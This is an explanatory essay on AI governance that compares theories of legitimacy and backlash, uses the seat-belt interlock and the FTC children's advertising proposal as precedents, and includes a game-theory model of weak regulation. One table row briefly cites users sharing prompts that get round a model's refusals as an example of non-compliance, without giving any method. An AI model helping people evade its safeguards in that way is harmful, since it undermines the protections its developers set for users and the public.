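# Expanding control over AI: resistance, legitimacy and whether safety measures last

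## What is being expanded, who is governed, and what counts as backlash

Control over artificial intelligence (AI) is the power to decide which AI systems companies may build, who may use them and for what purposes. Governments hold some of this power over the companies that develop AI, and those companies hold some over their own models and the people who use them. Between 2023 and 2026 both widened their control, often in the name of safety. Critics called some of these steps overreach, meaning that they went beyond what the government or company had the authority to do, or beyond what was needed.

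Critics who say that control over AI goes too far usually also predict that people will resist it, so that an overreaching safety measure may not last as long as a modest one would have. Evidence can test this prediction only once its terms are clear, and "control", "legitimate" and "backlash" can each mean several things.

"The governed" are whoever is subject to a given control. A safety statute mostly governs developers, while a developer's terms of use govern business customers and individual users, and the wider public lives with the results. A national law can also govern a lower level of government by displacing its laws (pre-emption). Some organisations both govern and are governed, as when a developer answers to a regulator and sets rules for its own customers.

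### Where control comes from, and how it widens

Control over AI has three sources. The first is standing law, such as the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which a legislature or agency makes in advance for a whole class of actors. Companies can read it before they act and can usually comment on it before it is adopted.

Ad hoc control is an order that the executive branch aims at a particular firm or model when no general rule for the situation exists. One example is the June 2026 export-control order on models from Anthropic, an American AI developer. An ad hoc order may still rest on a valid statute.

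A developer's control over its model and users rests on ownership and contract. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, writes the terms of use, and decides who gets access to which version. Users have no vote in these decisions, though they can usually switch to another provider.

Any of these can widen in four ways:

- **More actors covered.** The draft AI Act that the European Commission published in 2021 set no separate duties for makers of general-purpose models; the Act that the EU adopted in 2024 does.
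- **More conduct covered.** A legislature might extend a testing duty from the models a company releases to those it uses only in-house.
- **Stronger powers.** A regulator that could only ask for a safety report might gain the power to block a release.
- **New uses of an old power.** In October 2023 President Biden invoked the Defense Production Act of 1950, a law about industrial supplies for national defence, to require reports from developers training very large models.

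The last of these is the hardest to notice because the text of the law stays the same while its use changes. People also suspect it most readily of scope creep, which is the growth of a power beyond its original purpose without new authorisation. Still, each of the four can be proper, and how far a control has spread does not settle whether anyone had the right to spread it.

### Two meanings of legitimacy, and three grounds for it

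That right is a matter of legitimacy, a word with two meanings that writers easily confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes them. In the descriptive sense, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, a power is legitimate when the people under it believe that it is. Weber traced this belief to tradition, faith in a leader or trust in the legality of the order. He thought it important because it makes an order more stable than self-interest or habit does.

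In the normative sense, a power is legitimate when it is justified, whatever anyone believes. Philosophers disagree about what justifies it. John Locke based legitimacy mainly on consent, and held that an authority loses its claim to obedience when it oversteps the bounds of natural law. For Joseph Raz, the test is whether people act better on the reasons they already have when they follow the authority than when they judge for themselves. On Raz's account, a small AI company that has good reason not to release a dangerous model, but no means of testing for the danger, may have grounds to defer to a competent regulator. A company with its own testing laboratory would lack those grounds.

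Normative and sociological legitimacy don't always coincide. People subject to a justified order can see it as a power grab, and users may willingly accept a restriction that nobody had the right to impose. Resistance depends on what people believe, and so, in part, does durability (how long a measure stays in force and keeps its effect). From here on, "legitimacy" alone therefore means sociological legitimacy, the belief among the governed that a power is rightfully held and exercised. The other sense is always written in full as "normative legitimacy".

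The political theorist David Beetham argued against Weber that power is legitimate when people's beliefs can justify it, rather than when people believe it is legitimate. A survey that asks whether people trust an AI regulator therefore measures only part of what matters for legitimacy. People who have never heard of a rule may still hold standards that it violates, and they could start to object as soon as someone points this out. Most of this theory is also about states and needs some adjustment to fit companies, because a customer can leave a service far more easily than a citizen can leave a country. This difference is smaller when only a few companies sell comparable models.

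The governed might think a control rightful on three grounds, known as input, output and throughput legitimacy. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf worked with the first two, and Vivien Schmidt developed the third. *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* (Schmidt and Wood, 2019) defines all three with the European Union in mind. Input legitimacy comes from citizens' participation and the government's response to it. Output legitimacy comes from results. Throughput legitimacy comes from what happens inside the institutions between input and output, which Schmidt and Wood judge by accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness. Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2010) describes input as participation *by* the people, output as policy *for* the people, and throughput as including consultation *with* the people.

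Suppose a country sets up an agency to license powerful AI models. The agency has input legitimacy if an elected legislature created it after open debate. It has throughput legitimacy if it consults companies and the public, publishes its reasons and answers to someone for its mistakes. It has output legitimacy if it keeps dangerous models off the market and approves useful ones.

Scholars often assume that input and output can offset each other, so that good results make up for thin participation, and voters forgive a disappointing policy that they chose themselves. According to Schmidt and Wood, throughput works differently. Good procedure cannot make up for poor results or a lack of participation, but bad procedure can discredit a policy that works and that citizens had a part in. If that carries over to AI, an agency that holds a fair hearing before refusing a licence is protected against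 complaints about its procedure, but not against complaints about results or participation. The standards within throughput can also conflict, as when greater transparency reveals how few groups the agency consulted.

Schmidt and Wood offer these as standards for evaluating institutions. Surveys and experiments are needed to find out whether developers and users apply the same standards when they decide whether to comply or resist.

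### What counts as backlash

"Backlash" is a looser word than "legitimacy". Madsen, Cebulak and Wiebusch (2018), in *Backlash against International Courts*, call backlash a "folk notion", a term they borrow from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. They argue that the word conveys a strong reaction but little about who is reacting, what they want or what comes of it.

Zürn and Alter's *Theorizing Backlash Politics* (2020) defines backlash strictly, as political resistance that meets three conditions. It must have a retrograde objective, meaning it seeks a return to an earlier state of affairs. Its goals or tactics must be extraordinary, outside what people expect of normal opposition. And it must have entered mainstream public debate.

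The middle condition uses "or", but Speyer, in *Backlash*, gives the same definition with "and", which makes it narrower. For example, a company might file a routine lawsuit asking a court to strike down a safety regulator, rather than just one of its decisions. Because the tactic is ordinary even though the goal is not, the suit can qualify as backlash only with "or". The wider wording seems to fit AI better, because the companies most affected have lawyers and lobbyists and little need for street protests.

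In *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State*, Patashnik (2022) defines policy backlash far less strictly, as widely noticed resistance to an actual or attempted change in the policy status quo. His examples include resistance by labour unions and environmentalists to the North American Free Trade Agreement, by teachers' unions to school accountability reforms, and by American drivers to a 1970s federal rule that new cars must not start until the driver had buckled up.

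Resistance to the seat-belt rule clearly counts as backlash under Patashnik's definition. Under Zürn and Alter's, the objective was retrograde enough, since drivers wanted cars that started as they used to, but complaining to a member of Congress is an ordinary tactic for an ordinary goal, so resistance of that kind would not qualify. The definitions also differ on attempted changes. Patashnik includes them, so a noisy campaign that kills an AI safety bill before the vote counts as backlash. Zürn and Alter's definition fits that case poorly, because the bill has not yet changed anything and there is no earlier state to go back to.

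SoRelle (2025), in a review of Patashnik's book *Countermobilization*, asks whether the looser definition also covers ordinary politics, such as patients organising over the cost of their managed-care health plans. She suggests reserving the word "backlash" for reactions to a real or perceived loss of status. By that definition, a company that lobbies against the cost of a reporting duty is engaged in interest-group politics, not backlash.

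Backlash is also hard to measure. Patashnik coded 1,932 *New York Times* articles on domestic policy from 1960 to 2019 that mention the term, as a rough indicator of backlash over time. The count peaked at 171 articles in 1964 and was 102 in 2017. It reflects what journalists chose to call backlash, so it could rise just because the word became fashionable.

The strict definition also misses things that may be more important. Saffon and Benítez-Jiménez (2026), in *Backlash Against Rights*, describe "veiled backlash", in which opponents of a policy gain dominant influence inside state agencies and make the policy ineffective through many small steps. Each step looks like routine legal work, and the public may never hear of it. A definition that requires entry into mainstream debate excludes this. If the new leadership of an AI regulator quietly stopped opening investigations, the statute would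 be unchanged but unenforced, and Zürn and Alter's definition would not count this as backlash.

Some scholars doubt that a sharper definition is the answer. In *Climate policy backlash*, Patterson, Kaiser and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature on resistance to climate measures and found four competing accounts of backlash: reactionary behaviour, countermobilisation by affected interests, emancipatory action, and ordinary politics. They caution against defining the concept too neatly, because the same episode can be ordinary and extraordinary at once. That describes the phenomenon fairly, but it is less help in deciding whether a particular AI law met with backlash. A definition between the strict and the loose ones is serviceable for that purpose: backlash is abrupt, widely noticed resistance that seeks to reverse a measure, often by going beyond ordinary opposition.

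### Pushback, non-compliance and exit

Most opposition is milder than that. Madsen and colleagues use "pushback" for resistance that tries to reverse a particular development while accepting the authority of the institution behind it, and "backlash" for resistance that attacks the authority itself. The Brighton Declaration of 2012 was pushback: European governments pressed the European Court of Human Rights to defer more to national institutions, and the court continued to operate. The Southern African Development Community faced backlash when its member states suspended its tribunal after a ruling on land rights in Zimbabwe. For AI, pushback means opposition within accepted rules, such as lobbying, litigation or comments on a draft regulation.

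Madsen, Cebulak and Wiebusch, in *Special Issue* (2018), drew on five case studies of international courts and found that backlash was very rare and pushback widespread. They suggest that a lack of adequate channels for disagreement contributes to the pushback. Five cases about courts are weak evidence about AI, but they are a reason not to assume that every complaint about a safety rule is the start of a backlash. Madsen and colleagues also argue that resistance can build slowly or arrive all at once, rather than always escalating step by step.

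The governed have two other options that involve no public argument. Non-compliance means staying within a control's reach and breaking or evading it. Exit means leaving its reach by changing product, supplier or jurisdiction. Madsen and colleagues group exit with backlash, because a state that withdraws from a court has given up on the system. With AI, the two are better treated separately, since a user who moves to another chatbot may not care what happens to the first one's rules.

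| Form | What the governed do | An AI example | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | Oppose a measure by accepted means, and accept the authority behind it | A trade association objects to a draft reporting rule | Consultation responses, court filings, lobbying records |
| Backlash | Resist abruptly and publicly, to reverse the measure | A public campaign to abolish a new AI regulator | Press coverage, protests, repeal bills |
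| Non-compliance | Break or evade the rule while remaining under it | Users share prompts that get round a model's refusals | Audits, enforcement cases, a developer's abuse logs; much stays hidden |
| Exit | Move out of reach | A customer switches to a model that it can download and run itself | Usage and sales figures, relocations; the motive is hard to establish |

Someone who looks only at newspapers and legislatures will find pushback and backlash but miss other responses. A developer whose new restrictions caused no outcry may still have lost a tenth of its customers, or led its users to lie about what they are doing. The categories can also overlap. Saffon and Benítez-Jiménez cite research on corporations accused of complicity in human rights violations, whose lawyers used delay so effectively that lawful procedure became a way to avoid complying.

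### Three views of what expansion does

There are three competing views of what happens when control over AI expands. The *overreach view* is that control beyond what the governed will accept provokes backlash, which makes safety measures end sooner. The *organised-interests view* is that resistance comes mainly from the companies and groups burdened by the controls, while most of the public wants more control than there is now. The *authorisation view* is that people judge a control by who authorised it and how fairly it operates, and will tolerate a broad one if they approve of both.

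Explanations of resistance differ on whether it is caused by a rule's scope or by the way officials adopt it. If scope is the cause, a narrow rule is less likely to provoke resistance than a broad one, however officials adopt it. If the way it is adopted is the cause, a narrow order that an executive issues overnight could provoke more anger than a sweeping statute passed after two years of hearings.

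The overreach and organised-interests views also differ on who resists. Under the first, resentment should appear among the governed at large, while under the second, resistance should come from trade associations. Real episodes tend to be mixed. Patashnik finds that backlashes are rarely wholly spontaneous or wholly contrived. Madsen and colleagues observe that pushback against courts very often begins among legal experts and seems to become backlash only when other groups join in.

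The remaining dispute is whether resistance undoes the measure. Madsen and colleagues insist that resistance be studied separately from its outcome, because a researcher who collects only the successful cases will conclude that resistance succeeds. Patashnik notes that backlash does not always lead to reversal and that existing programmes remain hard to dismantle, though those who lose one round now have more reason to fight the next. Defenders of the overreach view therefore have to show both that an AI rule made people angry and that someone repealed the rule, weakened it or stopped enforcing it because of that anger.

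## The view that overreach provokes backlash and undoes safety measures

According to the overreach view, backlash begins when a government or company imposes a safety measure that noticeably burdens people. Those people organise against it, and other groups with their own grievances join them. Together they get the unpopular measure repealed, along with useful rules. If this happens often, a regulator who asks for less will protect people better in the long run.

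The sequence from overreach to backlash to repeal can stop at any point. People may tolerate a burden they notice, or lack the money and contacts to fight it. Legislators may amend a rule instead of repealing it. Supporters of the view therefore have to explain when overreach leads to repeal, and the most developed explanations come from research on American domestic policy.

### How a policy makes its own opponents

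Research on policy feedback, or how a policy affects later politics, began with programmes that built their own support. Patashnik gives the example of Medicare, the US health insurance scheme for older people, which conservatives did not try to repeal after Congress enacted it. He argues that such programmes took root when the two parties fought less fiercely than they do now. The Affordable Care Act of 2010, which extended health insurance, faced a ten-year battle after it passed.

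A policy can weaken its own support over time, an effect called *self-undermining feedback*, for which Patashnik cites the political scientists Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver. This can happen in three ways. The policy may hurt a well-organised group in a way nobody foresaw. Politicians may rally voters around what the policy has taken from them, since voters tend to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. Or an alternative may appear that was not available when the policy began.

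Suppose a country requires licences for powerful AI models. Hospitals might find that licensing delays software they rely on, a candidate might campaign on bringing back a chatbot people liked, or researchers might invent a quick safety test that makes licensing look clumsy. In the last case, licensing loses support even though nobody resents it, so a policy can undermine itself without overreaching.

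Backlash is an extreme case of this kind of feedback. In *Countermobilization*, Patashnik argues that policies provoke it when they impose losses, overreach, or challenge arrangements people are strongly attached to. SoRelle summarises his conditions as motives, means and opportunities. Overreach is only one possible motive. Others are burdens that fall heavily on a few people and benefits for people the public thinks undeserving. Opponents also need enough resources to keep going and somewhere to take their complaint. The American system helps them because they can approach many policymakers to find one they can persuade.

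For AI, this theory implies that a narrow rule could meet more determined opposition than a broad one. A rule that covers only the companies building the most powerful models concentrates its costs on a few rich firms with the means to fight it. A broad rule spreads its costs over thousands of businesses, each of which may care too little to organise.

The people a safety rule protects are also badly placed to defend it. Patashnik (2019), in *Limiting Policy Backlash*, argues that backlash particularly threatens policies that serve large, poorly organised groups such as consumers, because their opponents can out-lobby them. Most of his eight ways to prevent backlash concern the policy's design or the coalition against it, rather than how much the policy does. They include dividing the interests of the opposing groups and relying on taxes that people hardly notice. Anyone who values transparency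 has reason to object to the second, because people can't criticise a control they don't notice, even when it deserves criticism.

Patashnik's evidence that backlash has spread is a count of *New York Times* articles about it. Three of the five years with the most articles were in the 2010s. In the 1960s the articles were largely about civil rights, while by the 2010s they also covered health care, trade and immigration. The vast majority described conservative reactions.

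The count can't show how likely a given policy is to meet backlash. It covers one newspaper, and a single long fight can produce dozens of articles. It also doesn't account for how many policies were adopted. Patashnik names the growth of federal activity as one cause of the rise, together with party polarisation and cultural change. If the government adopts twice as many policies and the same share of them meets backlash, the number of backlashes doubles even though no policy has become more likely to provoke one.

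### Who makes the argument about AI

Both safety advocates who want narrow rules and opponents of broad regulation argue that overreach provokes backlash and undoes safety measures. The most prominent statement of this view comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He writes that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people warning about AI became the most prominent, and called for extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He thinks backlash and cultural polarisation were inevitable. By 2025 and 2026, he says, many political decisions were about AI's opportunities and no longer about its risks. He warns against the argument that a threat to humanity justifies any measure, because "in practice this attitude simply leads to backlash".

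Amodei advises intervening "as surgically as possible". He thinks rules should be simple, avoid collateral damage and impose the least burden necessary. Governments should start with limited rules and see whether the evidence supports stronger ones. He also has reasons for this that don't depend on backlash: regulation often backfires, and it can destroy economic value or coerce people who may turn out to be right about the risks.

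The backlash he describes also differs from the sequence above. By 2024, governments had adopted so few extreme AI safety measures that hardly anyone had lost anything because of them. On his account, people reacted to what advocates said and demanded. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objects that this blames the people giving the warnings for the hostility they met.

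Amodei's essay also contains a rival explanation. He says that US policymakers have largely rejected even Anthropic's "seemingly common-sense proposals" because companies could make trillions of dollars a year from AI. If light measures fail for that reason, moderation does less to make safety measures last than the overreach view implies.

A few months later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asked for much more. He now wants binding rules modelled on aviation safety, with outside testers examining large models and the government able to block a release. He says the evidence has changed, mainly because Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview showed that AI poses serious cybersecurity risks. He still wants to limit that power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the others. He had also had mixed feelings about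 California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic AI risks, because he feared writing the wrong rules too early. Such rules would bind the company Amodei runs, so he has an interest in light ones, but here he was arguing for heavier ones.

The later essay also mentions a "remarkable public backlash against unregulated approaches to AI", which he thinks has made policymakers more willing to act. If he is right, governments can also provoke backlash by controlling AI too little, a possibility the overreach view does not account for.

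Opponents of broad regulation draw a more cautious lesson from the January essay. A commentator in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes the essay's passage about extreme demands to argue against acting too early, and complains that policymakers are rushing ahead with AI rules. Amodei and this commentator can agree that a rule is premature but disagree about whether a stronger one should ever follow.

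### The trade-off in invented numbers

The case for narrow rules depends on a trade-off between how much a rule does each year and how long it survives. The figures here are fictional. A broad AI safety rule gives 10 units of protection a year and has a 25% chance of repeal each year. A narrow rule gives 4 units and has a 5% chance. Both rules last through their first year, and a repealed rule never returns. The expected total is then

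total = B × (1 − (1 − q)ᴺ) / q

where B is the protection per year, q the yearly chance of repeal and N the number of years.

| Rule (invented figures) | Protection per year | Yearly chance of repeal | Expected total over 10 years | Expected total over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 10 | 25% | 37.7 | 39.9 |
| Narrow | 4 | 5% | 32.1 | 51.3 |

The broad rule is ahead after 10 years, but the narrow rule overtakes it in year 14 and is well ahead after 20. By then, the broad rule has less than a 1% chance of still being in force, compared with 38% for the narrow one.

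Small changes to the inputs reverse the result. If the broad rule's yearly chance of repeal is 19% instead of 25%, it also leads over 20 years, by 51.9 to 51.3. The narrow rule does better if, as claimed, repeal takes useful rules with it. If an older rule worth 2 units a year falls whenever the legislature repeals the new one, the 10-year totals, including the older rule, become 45.3 with the broad rule and 48.2 with the narrow one, so the narrow rule leads over that period too.

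The choice between the two rules also depends on when the danger is expected. The broad rule gives more expected protection than the narrow one in each of the first four years, and less from the fifth year on. Amodei thinks that AI systems more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields could be one or two years away, though he says they may take considerably longer. On these numbers, someone who expects the worst danger that soon has a reason to choose the broad rule even though it may not last, and the durability argument is strongest for people who expect the danger later.

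Nobody has measured any of the four inputs for an AI rule. There is no agreed unit of protection, and AI statutes are too new to estimate a yearly chance of repeal. It is also doubtful that this chance stays constant. Opposition might be fiercest just after a rule takes effect and fade as companies adapt, or it might grow with each company the rule affects. The formula also leaves out the possibility that a narrow rule could produce evidence that justifies a stronger one, as Amodei hopes transparency laws will. Earlier safety rules can't supply these inputs, but they do show whether overreach ever provokes a backlash that undoes safety measures.

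### The seat-belt interlock

By the early 1970s American law required seat belts in new cars, but few people wore them. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) cites a survey in which 9 to 16% of drivers of cars from the 1968 to 1971 model years used the lap belt alone, and fewer used both lap and shoulder belts. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), wanted air bags or automatic belts. When those were delayed, it required an interlock as a stopgap. From 15 August 1973, new cars without automatic protection had to have this device, which kept the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up.

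The seat-belt interlock raised belt use at first. Researchers watching traffic in six areas saw 59% of drivers belted in 1974 cars, which had the interlock, against 28% in 1973 cars, which had only a buzzer and a light. But the gain shrank as many drivers disconnected the device or found ways round it, and others wrote to Congress. The 1974 Time article *SAFETY* reports that the House, impressed by the "volume and vehemence" of the mail, voted 339 to 49 against the interlock. Congress ended the requirement in October 1974, and President Ford's signing statement (Ford Library, 1974) called the system "intensely unpopular with the American motorist".

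When Congress repealed the interlock requirement, which had been in force for about 14 months, it also barred NHTSA from requiring any buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. According to Jalopnik's *There Was Once A Time When Consumers Fought To Make Their Cars*, it also gave itself 60 days to veto any federal air-bag standard. The short reminder that replaced the interlock had almost no effect. In a 1976 study of rental cars leaving Phoenix airport, which the Transportation Research Board describes, 13.1% of drivers with the reminder wore belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers without one. When a petitioner asked for stronger reminders in 1998, more than two decades after the repeal, NHTSA answered that it lacked the authority.

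The seat belt interlock fits the overreach view about as well as any historical case. Drivers felt the burden every time they started their cars, they complained in large numbers, and Congress responded. It's less clear what they were objecting to. In a 1978 national survey, Americans preferred by two to one that the government require automatic crash protection in new cars rather than force people to buckle up through interlocks or laws and fines. They seem to have accepted broad regulation of car makers but disliked being compelled themselves.

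NHTSA had also prepared badly. The board found that the agency had funded only one study before issuing the rule. In that study, drivers of rental cars wore belts on 56% of trips with an interlock and about 50% with just a reminder, a difference that was not statistically significant. A third of drivers said they would disconnect either system in their own car. The agency therefore had little reason to expect the interlock to work much better than the reminder, and some warning that people would disconnect it. Better testing might have saved the milder tools, regardless of whether the government had the right to require the interlock.

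Later seat-belt laws are harder to reconcile with the overreach view. New York passed a law in 1984 that required people to wear belts, and by 1992 so had 42 states and the District of Columbia. Belt use rose from 14% to 62% over those years, and Marist Poll's *Time Machine* puts it at 91.3% in 2025. These laws lasted even though they used the fines that the public had liked less in 1978. They also had the support of the best-organised companies. A federal regulation of 1984 offered to drop the requirement for automatic protection if state belt laws covered two-thirds of the population, and the car industry lobbied hard for the laws.

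### The children's advertising proposal

In April 1978 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, proposed restrictions on television advertising to children. Three advocacy groups had petitioned it to act, and the head of the Food and Drug Administration had urged it to, citing the harm that heavily advertised sugary products did to teeth. *Advertising to Kids and the FTC* (Beales, 2004) describes a proposal that would have banned all television advertising to audiences with a significant share of children too young to understand the purpose of advertising. For audiences of older children, it would have banned advertisements for the foods worst for teeth and made other advertisers of sugary food pay for health messages. Westen, who ran the proceeding, recalls in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children* (2006) that people later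 called it the most radical initiative any agency had conceived.

Congress intervened before the FTC had adopted a rule. It let the agency's funding lapse, and the FTC briefly closed in the spring of 1980. Congress then barred the FTC from using unfairness as the basis for a rule in this proceeding. In 1981 the FTC's staff recommended dropping the matter. They still considered advertising to young children a legitimate concern but had found no workable remedy. Congress did not reauthorise the agency for more than a decade. Riegel (1981), in *The FTC in the 1980's*, calls the episode "a major backlash movement" and notes that Congress also cut the FTC's authority over funerals, product standards, insurance and certain trademarks.

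Two senior FTC officials have given opposing explanations. Beales, who directed the agency's Bureau of Consumer Protection when he wrote, accepts that industries lobbied but says Congress was mainly reacting to a proposal widely seen as "grossly overreaching". As evidence, he quotes an editorial in the *Washington Post*, which usually supported an active FTC, saying the plan would make the agency "a great national nanny". He contrasts the proposal with the agency's successful cases, such as those against advertisements that showed a doll or a model helicopter doing things it couldn't do. Parents could refuse to buy sugary cereal, but they could not prevent that kind of deception.

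Pertschuk (1981), the FTC's chairman at the time, gives a different account in *Stoning the National Nanny*. He agrees that the editorial was a disaster, because it turned the agency from a defender of the family into a threat to parents, but he describes a business campaign that went far beyond children's advertising. At one time or another, a committee or a whole chamber of Congress voted to stop nearly every major FTC rule, case or investigation that worried an industry. Lobbyists even attacked a ruling that made door-to-door encyclopaedia sellers show a card identifying themselves as sales representatives, and they asked Congress to block the agency's efforts to remove excessive regulation of the professions. Pertschuk says that by the mid-1970s, before the advertising proposal existed, Congress had begun giving business what it wanted.

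Both men had something at stake, Beales because he was arguing against new calls to restrict food advertising and Pertschuk because he was defending his own record. Pertschuk does concede, though, that the FTC had proposed rules that were too broad and had neglected its relations with Congress. Neither bases his case on an opinion poll. Pertschuk mentions a senator who heard complaints about the FTC at "every Kiwanis or Rotary luncheon" in Missouri, which were gatherings of business people.

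The attack on the encyclopaedia card shows that a modest rule could provoke opposition too. The advertising proposal may have discredited the whole agency and exposed its modest rules to attack, or businesses may have wanted to cut the FTC back anyway and used the proposal as an excuse. A narrower proposal would have spared the agency a good deal of trouble if the first explanation is right, but would have helped it little if the second is.

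### Emergency health powers and Stockholm's road charge

After the Covid-19 restrictions, some American states limited the powers used to impose them. In March 2021 Ohio's legislature overrode the governor's veto of a bill that let legislators cancel state health orders. That May, Pennsylvania voters narrowly approved a constitutional amendment that ends a governor's emergency declaration after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. Other states also passed limits.

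These limits will apply in the next epidemic however severe it is, so they show how resistance to one measure can weaken protection against a different danger. It is less certain that overreach caused them. Pennsylvania's governor can still declare an emergency, and Ohio's health officials can still issue orders, but in both states the legislature now has more say over how long they last. Voters and legislators who wanted that change may have objected to the restrictions, or to one official deciding alone for so long. Party rivalry doesn't fully explain the change either, because although Pennsylvania had a Democratic governor and a Republican legislature, Ohio's were both Republican.

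In Stockholm, opposition faded after a control took effect. From January through July 2006, the city ran a trial that charged drivers to cross the boundary of its inner districts. Most residents had opposed the idea. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth, and in September a narrow majority of the city's voters backed the charge, although most of the surrounding municipalities that held their own votes rejected it. The charge became permanent in August 2007, and later surveys found that about two-thirds or more of residents supported it.

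The charge imposed a visible loss on drivers every day, which on the overreach view should have made it fragile. It may have survived because residents could see emptier streets within weeks, and because opponents knew that the trial had an end date and that a vote would follow. A legislature could copy the end date and the vote for an AI rule, but visible benefits would be much harder to arrange, because the benefits of a successful AI safety rule are mostly accidents that never happen. The interlock therefore looks like the closer parallel, but state seat belt laws lasted even though nobody could see the injuries they prevented.

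### The trouble with famous failures

The interlock and the advertising proposal are well known because Congress stopped them. Suppose that legislatures adopt 100 strict safety measures and repeal 5 after a public outcry. Anyone who studies only those 5 will find an outcry every time and learn nothing about the other 95. Strict measures also need to be compared with modest ones. If legislatures repeal 5 in 100 of those too, strictness makes no difference to the repeal rate. Stockholm is a biased example in the other direction, since people who favour road charges cite it because it worked. Patashnik does better than most by including episodes without backlash, such as the bailout of American savings and loan associations, but he chose his case studies rather than sampling them. Only a study that selects strict policies regardless of their outcomes can show how often they meet backlash.

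The famous cases show that the whole sequence can happen, and that a regulator can lose far more in a repeal than the rule that provoked it. But they can't be used to estimate the 25% and 5% in the arithmetic, and the advice to stay narrow depends on the gap between those two figures.

Measuring that gap also requires a way to recognise overreach before the outcome is known. If people call a measure overreaching only once it has failed, the claim that overreach leads to failure is true by definition. Opinion at the time of the decision, the obvious test, was a poor guide in these cases. Pertschuk wrongly judged that few members of Congress would side with "junk food" advertisers against children. Belt laws spread even though Americans in 1978 preferred automatic protection to them, and Stockholm kept its charge even though most residents had opposed it before it began.

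## The view that organised interests resist while the public wants more control

The organised-interests view starts from a difference in who notices a rule. Millions of drivers felt the seat-belt interlock every time they started the car, whereas hardly anyone outside an AI company would notice a rule that made it publish its safety tests. The few firms that would pay for most AI safety rules have a strong reason to organise against them, while each member of the public gains too little from the rules to organise in support. A legislator can infer from loud opposition to a bill that it would cost somebody money, but can infer very little about whether most of the public would accept it.

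On this view, a government gains little by scaling back a rule to avoid backlash, because the firms will fight the weaker rule too. The greater danger is too little control, which makes a government lose legitimacy with people who wanted protection and can see they didn't get it.

### Firms that ask for rules and then fight them

The AI Now Institute, a policy research institute critical of the large technology companies, argues that AI companies turned against regulation after saying in 2023 that they wanted it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that year that regulation was essential. Fifteen months later, by AI Now's account, he was lobbying against a minor safety provision. The institute's main example is SB 1047, a Californian bill on catastrophic AI risks. AI Now says the bill would have required only basic documentation and review, only from the largest companies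 and only for a very narrow class of models. Much of the industry fought it. Anthropic opposed it at first and then gave it hedged support, eight Democratic members of Congress warned about its effect on the state's "innovation economy", and Governor Newsom vetoed it.

SB 1047 was narrow but still met resistance, which counts somewhat against the overreach view. However, it is only one bill, and some critics may have sincerely thought it premature, as Amodei feared.

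Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) reverses the overreach argument by predicting a backlash against the AI industry and the politicians close to it for controlling AI too little. It argues that cars, television and the internet all went through the same cycle, in which advocates promised wide benefits, problems piled up, and the public demanded intervention. The article cites a 2025 survey in which 72% of American adults had concerns about AI. It gives no timescale for the cycle, which makes the prediction hard to refute.

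The Los Angeles Times column *Of course the government should regulate AI* argues that industries ask to be involved in regulation in order to weaken it. In 2022 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried urged Congress to put his industry under an overstretched regulator rather than an aggressive, well-funded one. The column treats the White House accord of September 2026 as another example. Executives of six technology companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but the text did not mention government oversight.

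### Do large developers want rules as a barrier?

Market liberals agree that the industry shapes its own rules, but they conclude that there should be fewer rules. In the libertarian magazine Reason, Nick Gillespie recalls what Mark Zuckerberg said in 2018, when Congress was considering rules for social media. Zuckerberg said that a company as large as Facebook has the resources to comply, while a smaller one just getting started might struggle. This is an argument about regulatory capture, in which firms turn regulation to their own advantage. If this argument applies to AI, a large developer that calls for regulation is trying to keep competitors out, and the public will have fewer products to choose from if it gets the controls it demands.

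Regulatory capture is a poor explanation of the fights over AI rules so far, because it predicts that large developers would back the rules, and only some do. Anthropic pays for campaigns in favour of stricter rules, while OpenAI's president pays for campaigns against them, and Meta has set up its own political committee partly to fight state regulation. The design of the rules doesn't fit the capture explanation well either. According to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*, the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 applied only to AI companies with more than $100 million in revenue, so a start-up would have been exempt until it grew large. Requiring a licence for every model would keep out new competitors far more effectively, so capture is a real risk with some designs.

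Many Americans are also suspicious of regulations drafted by the AI industry. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults, 43% said that such regulations mainly benefit the companies, and 9% said they mainly protect the public.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

There is another reason why a developer might ask for regulation, and it comes from game theory. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model two companies. A developer builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. They move in this order:

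1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer brings the model up to some level of safety, or withdraws.
4. The specialist raises the safety further, or withdraws. If either company withdraws, neither earns anything.

In the simplest version, safety is a single number and customers pay more for a safer product. Let *a* be the safety level the developer reaches, *s* the final level, and *d* the developer's share of the revenue. With the prices and cost rates set to 1, the payoffs are

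developer's payoff = d × s − a²

specialist's payoff = (1 − d) × s − (s − a)²

Because of the squared terms, each further step in safety costs more than the last. Without a rule, the specialist adds safety until the next step would cost more than it brings in, which happens at (1 − d)/2. The developer likewise stops at d/2. The two contributions add up to a final safety level of 0.5, however the companies split the revenue. With an equal split, each contributes 0.25.

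Now suppose that the regulator requires a final level of 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 that the product already reaches, and puts the duty on the specialist alone. Without the rule, the specialist would raise the product only to 0.25 if the developer spent nothing. The rule makes the specialist reach 0.49 whatever level it starts from, and it will do so as long as it makes any profit. The developer therefore spends nothing, and the product ends up slightly less safe, at 0.49 instead of 0.5.

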